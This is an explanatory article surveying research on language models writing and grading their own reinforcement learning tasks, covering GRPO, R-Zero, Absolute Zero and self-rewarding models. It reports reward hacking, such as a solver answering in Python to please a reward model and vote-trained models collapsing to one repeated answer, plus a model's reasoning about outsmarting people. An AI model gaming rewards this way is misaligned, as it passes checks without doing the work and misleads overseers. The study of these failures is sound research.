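# Can language models design the reinforcement learning tasks that train their successors?

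## What a reinforcement learning task is, and what designing one involves

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge, and reinforcement learning adds practice at reaching goals, such as solving an equation or repairing a program. According to Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the current wave of this training began with o1, which OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

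Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and good ones are expensive to make. If language models could make them, each model could help train a better one, which might then make better tasks. That would be one route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors that do the same. How much of the work models can take over depends on what designing a task involves.

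### The parts of a task

Barber and Denain define a task as a prompt that gives the model an objective, together with a grader that determines whether the model met it. The environment is the set of actions the model can take, plus the surroundings, such as a file system or a simulated website, that determine what those actions do. An environment that copies a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

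A software repository with a failing test is a good example. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 such tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. They built the collection to test finished models, but the same format is now used for training. The model receives a bug report or feature request, which averages 195 words, and the project's complete code, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a list of lines to add or remove. The human programmers' patches change about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

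The grader then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail because of the bug and should pass after the repair. The others are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass, to show that it did not break something else. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which uses this format, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A grader like this one, which scores attempts by running code, is a verifier. When no program can check the attempt, the grader may be another language model that judges it against written criteria.

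### How a model learns from its attempts

A widely used recipe for turning scores into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each round starts with a batch of tasks. The model attempts every task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The grader scores all of them. The algorithm then gives each attempt an "advantage", which measures how it did relative to the other attempts at the same task:

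advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This makes tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithm caps how strongly one update can push any token's probability up or down. The adjusted model then goes on to the next batch.

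Suppose the model tries to repair the repository eight times and two of its patches pass. The mean score is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one patch had passed, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. In this basic version, every token in an attempt carries the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the useless detours in a successful repair as strongly as the line that fixed the bug, and distinguishes the two only over many attempts.

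Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train a second network to predict how well the model will do, and compare each score with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory a second network would need. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more attempts per prompt, because it values each attempt only relative to the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16.

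### Why difficulty decides whether a task is useful

If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that group, whether the attempts all failed or all succeeded.

How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts. If the pass rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task with a 2% pass rate, that is about 85% with eight attempts and about 27% with 64. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ, so a task with a 98% pass rate is just as wasteful. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1.

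| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal | Average attempts until scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 50 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none | 3 |
| 98% | 85% | 27% | 50 |

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained small models to call external software tools and found that up to 80% of prompts produced no learning signal. They had already filtered overly easy and overly hard prompts out of one of their two training sets, but the filtering became outdated because a task's pass rate depends on both the task and the model, and changes as the model improves. Tasks the model had fully mastered in one pass through the data usually stayed mastered in the next, so the researchers could save time by skipping them.

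These empty groups still use computing time. In the household simulations of *Selective Rollout* (2026), where an attempt can run to 30 steps, generating attempts took about 95% of training time. In Liu and colleagues' setting, weight updates instead took three to five times as much computing time as generating attempts. A group with identical scores wastes the time spent generating it, and also wastes update time unless the trainer filters it out first.

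*DAPO* deals with the problem by discarding every group of answers that is all right or all wrong, and drawing more tasks until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this step to a system that already had four other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. None of the other four had added more than six points, though the order in which they were added may have affected the size of each gain.

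The rule that identical scores provide no training signal applies strictly only to algorithms that compare attempts within a group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* makes one attempt per prompt, so it has no groups. It still gives less priority to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, so designers have much the same need for tasks of medium difficulty.

People who build tasks ask for pass rates that fit this arithmetic. Several of those Barber and Denain questioned wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become solvable as training goes on. The same person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. But a pass rate of zero may mean either that the task is too hard for now or that it is broken, with a missing file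 or a test that no correct program could pass.

Telling these cases apart takes more attempts than training normally provides. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, looked at 218 hard maths problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. In a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They also tested how much a list of "hard" problems changes when it is drawn up a second time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63–73% of the problems on either list were on both, and they projected that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts. The model was very small (half a billion parameters), and the exact figures will differ elsewhere, but the cause is ordinary sampling error. By the calculation above, a designer who requires at least one success in 64 attempts will discard more than a quarter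 of the sound tasks whose true pass rate is 2%.

### Four design jobs

Making a task involves four separate jobs, and a model might do well at one of them while people still do the rest.

Someone has to choose or write the problems. Jimenez and colleagues chose theirs from about 90,000 changes that programmers had submitted to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the changes that resolved a reported issue and also altered the project's tests, then ran the code to check that at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems. The method produces realistic problems with little effort, but it can only find problems that somebody has already solved.

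Supplying the grade is a different kind of work, and it often shapes the problem. In SWE-bench, the programmers who fixed the bugs had also written the tests. For maths, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that each answer became a whole number, which a simple program can check reliably. Where the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asks for *a* + *b* + *c*. Even a verifier measures only what it checks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests even though some are better engineered than others.

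Designers also need to build an environment, although a maths problem that requires no tools can do without one. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formally define an environment by its possible states, the available actions, the rule by which an action changes the state, what the model can observe, and the reward. Their definition includes the grader in the environment, though usage in the field varies. It helps to separate the two because they fail in different ways. A repository can have excellent tests and still contain later versions of the code, where the model can look up the fix. This is reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and here it results from a flaw in the environment, not the grader.

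The remaining job is to decide which abilities to train. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has separate sections on reinforcement learning for software engineering, terminal use, maths and science, competitive coding, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. Choosing these areas requires a judgement about what is valuable and what will carry over to other work. Experiments in automatic task design often leave this judgement to people. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a model invent all of its own practice questions, but they first gave it a prompt that named the topic, such as algebra word problems.

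### Two meanings of "successor"

A model's successor can be the same model after another round of training, or a next-generation model that a company trains from scratch.

Most experiments test only further training of the same model. In Chen and colleagues' work, the proposer that writes the questions and the solver that answers them share one set of weights. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model plants bugs in working code and learns to repair them. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains the bug injector and the bug fixer separately, but both start as copies of the same base model.

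Cost is one likely reason. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and put it through two further stages of training before starting reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 graphics processors and more than 100 million attempts. Few research groups could run that process twice, once with tasks designed by people and once with tasks designed by an earlier model, to compare the results.

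Even if a model can write useful tasks for itself, it may not be able to do so for its successor. A model that practises on its own questions can keep them near its own level, because it improves in small steps. A successor may start well ahead of the model that wrote its tasks. It might then pass nearly all of them immediately, and with pass rates that high it would learn almost nothing. But a tested environment can still be used after the model that built it is replaced, and a verifier can grade solutions that its maker could not have found.

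### Where the idea came from

The idea that one learner can set tasks for another predates today's language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split an agent into two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice set a task by doing it, such as crossing a maze and flipping a switch, and Bob then had to undo the changes or, after a reset, repeat them. Alice's reward grew with the time Bob took and shrank with the time Alice took, which encouraged Alice to find the simplest tasks that Bob could not yet do. This practice helped Bob learn other tasks in the same surroundings faster, but the benefit shrank when the game trained habits that worked against the target task. At OpenAI, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, applied the scheme to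 a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranged objects on a table, and Bob had to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Bob learned to stack blocks although nobody had specified stacking as a training goal, while hand-designed training schedules failed to teach it. However, Bob failed every held-out block task when it did not also learn by imitating Alice's movements on the goals it had missed.

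Both versions of the game guarantee that a solution exists, at least where the environment can be reset, because Alice has just carried one out. Planting a bug in working code also guarantees a solution, since the original code is one. Posing a question in words does not. When Chen and colleagues moved the game to arithmetic and algebra, their proposer could pose a question without having solved it.

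## Models that write problems for themselves

In 2025, four research teams built systems in which a language model writes its own practice tasks, attempts them and trains on the results. *LongZero* (2026) groups three of these systems, Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, as work that removes human-written questions from training. The fourth, Language Self-Play, applies the idea to open-ended requests.

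All four run the same loop. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the scores determine a reward for each role. They differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from, since the proposer may not know it.

### Absolute Zero: tasks made from programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, solved this problem with Python. Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 4] gives the output 6. This yields three types of task:

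- **Deduction:** the solver gets the program and the input, and must predict the output, 6.
- **Abduction:** the solver gets the program and the output 6, and must find an input that produces it. The list [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4], because the grader runs the program on whatever input the solver offers.
- **Induction:** the solver gets a short description and a few input–output pairs, such as [1, 2, 4] → 6 and [3, 5] → 0, and must write the program. The grader also tests it on hidden pairs, such as [8, 1] → 8, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.

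The loop starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues note that the model could start without it. The model first writes a stock of triplets. After that, each prompt to the proposer contains six earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different, and the proposer produces a new program and input. For induction tasks, it instead takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. A Python interpreter runs the program to obtain the output, so the proposer does not have to supply the answer. The system discards programs that crash, use a module from a banned list, or return different results on two runs.

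The solver is the same model as the proposer, with a different prompt. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. To set the proposer's reward for a task, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that pass, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt fails. The rewards for both roles update one set of weights. The advantage compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

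Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way, mostly from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score across coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice tasks were programs. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. It also occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, including one that said it aimed to "outsmart" machines and people. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

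Starting from the Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. That model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same start. Among the other models that started from the Coder version, the best scored 44.3 after training on 22,000 coding problems. Self-written tasks were therefore competitive with human-written ones, but not clearly better.

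A proposer has to learn to format its tasks correctly before it can contribute to training. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a small reproduction in which three people spent five days training a 3-billion-parameter model on a single family of modular arithmetic problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 points, but the proposer did not learn the correct format until about step 180 of 200. When its format was wrong, the solver trained on problems generated in advance.

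### R-Zero: questions graded by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works without the interpreter. Its proposer writes maths questions in words, so no program can compute the answers. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same base model and then train separately. The loop needs no example problems, only a prompt for the proposer to act as an expert writer of competition problems.

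Each round has three stages. The first trains the proposer for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer. If *p* is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer earns

1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repetition. The penalty equals the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded questions, and the total cannot fall below zero. In the second stage the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. In the third, the solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 when it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The proposer also writes an answer of its own, but the system does not use it.

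Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 or 49.9 (the paper gives both figures). The 8-billion-parameter version gained about 5 points, and two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained between 2 and 3. The questions became harder. Judged by GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but 47% of the third round's. The majority votes also became less accurate.

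Practice on maths questions also improved scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but by less than the abstract of *R-Zero* reports. The abstract gives a gain of 7.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, which matches the 2025 results on the project page. Those results include the maths score in the average and give the untrained model 37.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. The later conference version gives the same untrained model 50.6. With the corrected score, and without maths in the average, the gain is 4.8 points.

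Removing either safeguard lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores. Without the repetition penalty, its maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Without the filter for medium difficulty, its general average fell from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the untrained model's 26.3. Huang and colleagues also tried training models on human-labelled maths problems after R-Zero. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points higher than with the human-labelled problems alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher.

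### Shorter prompts and open-ended requests

In Self-Questioning Language Models, Chen and colleagues use one model as both proposer and solver, starting from a prompt that names a topic. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question four times and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority. The proposer gets 1 unless the four answers are all the same or all different. For programming, where checking a solution is easier than writing one, the proposer also writes five unit tests. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, and the proposer gets 1 if the solver passes some but not all of them.

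Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. The Coder version of the model rose from 32% to 39% on competitive programming problems. These figures overstate what a user would get, because Chen and colleagues report the best test score from each run, and a user without the test answers couldn't tell which point in training scored best. They also ran a control that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format. The control raised accuracy on linear equations to 55%, so roughly 11 of the 16 points gained there may have little to do with better algebra. On multiplication the control reached only 83%, so formatting doesn't explain most of that gain.

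Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, turned to requests that have no single right answer, such as explaining a teaching method. Again one model plays both roles. As the proposer, it is prompted to write an input that will stress-test another model, and as the solver, it writes several replies. A separate reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scores them. The solver is trained to raise this score and the proposer to lower it, since the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score.

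In this form, the game sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to hack the reward by answering most requests in Python, even when code was no use. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score to both rewards. A frozen copy of the original model gives each exchange up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful reply. This rewards the proposer for requests that are hard for the solver but still make sense.

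Self-play training started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's replies with those of the original. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons. Against itself, the original model would win a third and tie another third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a standard set of instructions gave 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational questions but fell on a set of typical chatbot queries, probably because the proposer's requests were too uniform in style.

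### How the reward sets the difficulty

The proposer learns to write the problems that earn it the most reward, so its reward formula largely determines what the solver practises. The table compares three formulas, leaving out the repetition penalty in R-Zero and the quality score in Language Self-Play. For R-Zero, the first column is the share of answers that agree with the majority. For Language Self-Play, it assumes a grader that awards only 0 or 1.

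| Share of attempts that pass or agree | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Language Self-Play gives its proposer the highest reward, zero, when every attempt at a task fails. The proposer therefore scores best by writing impossible tasks, unless the quality score offsets this advantage. The published examples move in this direction. After 500 training steps, the proposer wrote a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it wrote a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, one for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses described the last two tasks as extremely hard, if not impossible.

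Absolute Zero's formula is nearly the same, though it looks quite different. Its values are exactly one higher in every row except the first, and adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing once the algorithm has subtracted the average. The only real difference is that the proposer gets zero reward for an impossible task. This matters a great deal because the worst possible task now gets one of the lowest rewards instead of the highest.

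Estimating the pass rate from eight attempts also makes the proposer's ideal task easier than the table suggests. A task with a true pass rate of 1/8 will often fail all eight attempts and earn nothing. If attempts are independent and the true pass rate is *s*, the average reward is (1 − *s*) − (1 − *s*)⁸, which peaks at about 0.65 when *s* is 26%. A task with a 1% pass rate earns only 0.07 on average, so the proposer is steered away from tasks that are possible but far too hard for the current solver.

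R-Zero rewards the proposer most for questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues justify this with a result from earlier work about *p*, the share of the solver's answers that are correct. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward, *p*(1 − *p*), sets a lower limit on how far the solver is from the best solver it could become, and it is largest at *p* = 1/2. But R-Zero measures only agreement. If a question lacks a condition and the solver reads it one way half the time and another way the other half, the question has no correct answer and still earns the full reward. Even when all ten answers differ, the agreement is 1/10 and the question earns 0.2. The filter later removes a question with ten different answers from the solver's training, but by then the proposer has already received its reward.

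Self-Questioning Language Models gives the proposer the same reward whenever the solver's answers are mixed, so the proposer has no incentive to aim for any particular difficulty within that range. In the programming version, the proposer can also earn the full reward by writing a faulty test, because a correct program passes only four of the five unit tests if the fifth expects the wrong output.

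None of these formulas measures what the solver would learn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends R-Zero to questions about images, says that the reward "captures only how confused the solver is". Two tasks with the same pass rate can exercise different skills. Later systems try to reward learning directly.

### How much the trained proposer adds

A model can write practice questions on request without being trained to. Researchers can measure what the proposer's reward contributes by training only the solver and comparing the result with the full system. All three groups that worked with maths or code did this. *CompassPlay* (2026) later repeated the test for Absolute Zero on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with three runs of the full system and one of the solver-only version.

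| System and test | Before training | Only solver trained | Both roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding and maths | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay*, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay*, maths | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters, maths | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion parameters, maths | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
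| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

In six of the eight rows, training only the solver produces at least two thirds of the gain, the exceptions being the smaller R-Zero model and the programming test. Where the two roles share weights, training the solver also changes the proposer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects. The runs were also short, and a trained proposer might matter more once an untrained one's questions become too easy for the solver. Still, most of the benefit in these experiments came from the model's existing ability to write reasonable problems rather than from learning to write better ones.

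Showing the proposer its earlier work seems to matter more than rewarding it. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its past triplets, the average score fell by 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 when they stopped training it. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training began. The prompt asked for a wide range of difficulty, but the questions were less varied than those written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

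### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both describe their systems as learning from "zero data", and Language Self-Play calls its method "data-free". These descriptions are true in the narrow sense that nobody gives the systems a set of practice problems, but they don't mean that the systems learn without human knowledge.

The largest human contribution is the pretrained base model, and the loop's gains depend heavily on it. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Wingard also worries that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are spurious. If so, part of their gain could come from drawing out abilities they acquired in pretraining, and the quality of the new tasks would matter less than it appears.

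The prompts also contain human judgement. R-Zero's prompt lists the fields of mathematics to draw on, discourages clichés and famous contest problems, and sets the difficulty so that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students should be able to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had to revise their prompts repeatedly to get usable questions and tests. Their arithmetic prompt specifies three-digit problems, and the test consists of three-digit multiplication. In Language Self-Play, people wrote the criteria for a good exchange, and the reward model reflects human preferences learned in its own training.

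Absolute Zero relies on a Python interpreter, which people built and which runs programs correctly however weak the model is. People also decided what counts as a valid program. The modules they banned include those for random numbers and the clock, which would make outputs unpredictable, and those for cryptographic hashing. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so an abduction task based on one would be valid but too hard to solve.

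The choice of domain may be the easiest of these contributions to remove. When Huang and colleagues edited R-Zero's prompt so that it no longer specified maths problems, the proposer wrote a mixture that included logic and common-sense questions. Average scores in both maths and general reasoning rose by about half a point for the 8-billion-parameter model and barely changed for the smaller one. But the researchers still chose the benchmarks that defined success, and the proposer could write only questions with short answers on which a vote makes sense.

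In these systems, the model writes the problems and, where the system uses votes or self-written tests, does part of the grading. People still provide the environment and largely decide what the model practises.

### Later systems on the same models

Newer methods have surpassed the first results. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on the same base models. SPICE lets the proposer draw on a collection of documents, R-Few shows it a few human-written examples, and DARC gives it documents and explicit difficulty targets. The paper's own system, DiagEvo, uses a second language model to diagnose why the solver failed, records recurring errors, and prompts the proposer to write questions that target them. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

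| System | Main outside help | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 41.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | none | 47.9 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| SPICE | documents | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| R-Few | human-written examples | 49.9 | 55.1 | not given |
| DARC | documents, difficulty targets | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 |
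| DiagEvo | diagnosing model | 53.5 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

Wei and colleagues ran the base models, R-Zero and DiagEvo themselves and took the other figures from the DARC paper, so differences of about a point mean little. Absolute Zero and R-Zero score about the same, even though Absolute Zero checks answers by running code and R-Zero relies on votes. DiagEvo's gain over the base model is nearly twice R-Zero's on both Qwen models and about 70% larger on OctoThinker.

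Every system that clearly improves on the original two adds something from outside the loop. DiagEvo adds the least. It needs no documents or example problems, but its diagnosing model has had instruction training that the solver lacks. The diagnosing model need not be large, since replacing the 4-billion-parameter version with one of 235 billion parameters raised scores by less than a point on each base model.

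## Models that grade their own answers

Absolute Zero can grade answers by running code, but no program can compute the right answer to a request for career advice, or to most maths questions posed in words. For these tasks, a closed loop has to get its grades from a model, either by taking a majority vote over the solver's own answers, as in R-Zero, or by having a judge score each answer.

### What a majority vote rewards

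Suppose a solver attempts a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. The wrong answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label, so the five wrong attempts earn a reward of 1 and the three right ones earn 0. GRPO then gives each wrong attempt an advantage of about 0.77 and each right attempt about −1.29, which makes the wrong answer more likely next time. If a verifier had assigned the rewards, the advantages would have had the same magnitudes but opposite signs.

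R-Zero's formula also gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 2|5/8 − 1/2| = 0.75 for this question. The reward would be the same if the five matching answers were right, so the proposer has no incentive to write questions on which the vote is correct.

A majority vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If it picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that as training on vote rewards continues, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

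Grading by a vote among the model's own answers conflicts with the need for questions of medium difficulty, because a vote is generally most reliable when nearly all the answers agree. R-Zero's filter removes questions with that much agreement, so the solver trains on ones where the vote is less reliable.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority voting separately from question writing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human-written maths questions without the answers, and rewarded each of its 32 attempts at a question for matching the majority answer. For comparison, they also trained the model with the real answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems that neither had trained on.

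The vote worked well at first. On two of the three training sets, the model's peak score matched the peak it reached when trained with real answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the score that training with real answers eventually produced. Training with the vote roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy in all three cases.

On the DAPO problems, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with real answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward from the vote jumped. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is reward hacking, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself and so earns the reward. The same collapse occurred on an easier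 training set when they trained for more than two passes through it.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- **Stopping early:** accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so 1% of the training problems, with their real answers, was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels in advance:** the untrained model voted once on every question, and training used those labels throughout. A single answer to everything then no longer earns a high reward. Training was much more stable and reached a similar peak.
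- **Using easier questions:** training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems avoided the collapse for three passes. Accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with real answers. Selecting questions by how strongly the votes agreed worked too, and this needs no answers.

Fixed labels worked well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the original model's votes rather than from labels that improved as the model did. But all these experiments used one model that already specialised in maths, so other models may collapse at a different point in training.

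A collapsed model may keep its other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on votes scored about the same on tests of code and general knowledge before and after their maths training collapsed. Their reasoning stayed largely structured, but they kept inserting the same wrong final answer. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text instead, but in both cases the model had learned to exploit the part of the output that the vote compares.

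The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a newer method, TTRL-Guard, that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. The survey adds that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement among them is no independent guarantee of correctness.

### How accurate the labels are

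When a model also writes the questions, the labels tend to get worse as training goes on. Huang and colleagues measured this for R-Zero by treating a stronger model's answers to the questions as correct. They did this once with GPT-4o and once with Google's Gemini, on different samples of questions. They also tested a version in which one model both proposed and solved the questions. The table gives their results for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose average maths score was 42.6 before training.

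| Round | Correct labels, by GPT-4o | Correct labels, by Gemini | Maths average | Correct labels, one model in both roles | Maths average, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | not given | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The two checks disagree by up to 14 points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both show a steep decline. Sharing one set of weights made the labels worse in every round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

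More surprisingly, the solver kept improving until about half of its labels were wrong. One likely reason is that many wrong labels do little damage. If none of the ten answers is right, the vote only favours one wrong answer over the others. A wrong label does harm when some of the answers are right but lose the vote, as in the example above.

Label accuracy alone doesn't determine when a run starts to decline. When Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, label accuracy in each round was nearly the same as for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model peaked after one round and the largest after three.

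Other systems show the same fall in accuracy. In *AERO* (2026), which also has a model write its own questions, majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round. Labels were considerably more accurate when the model tried to correct its own answers, but their accuracy fell too. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the model labels a pool of existing questions instead of writing new ones, and label accuracy rose over three rounds. As the solver improves, it labels the same questions more accurately, whereas R-Zero's proposer looks for new questions that split the improved solver's votes again.

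### A model as its own judge

Two good essays on the same subject will never match, so for open-ended requests a model has to judge quality directly.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an early version of this loop at Meta. They began by training Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, selected to agree with human rankings. Each further round had four steps:

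1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times, and the system averaged the scores. People had written the scoring criteria, a job that later systems give to models as well.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. The model trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

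The model trained on its own judgements only twice, because the first of the paper's three iterations was the training on human data. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday requests. The model won 9.9% of comparisons after the first iteration, 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third.

Its judging improved too. The share of answer pairs it ranked in the same order as people rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, so each round could supply slightly better training data for the next. The human judging examples had already raised the figure from 65.1% to 78.7%, a much larger gain than the loop produced.

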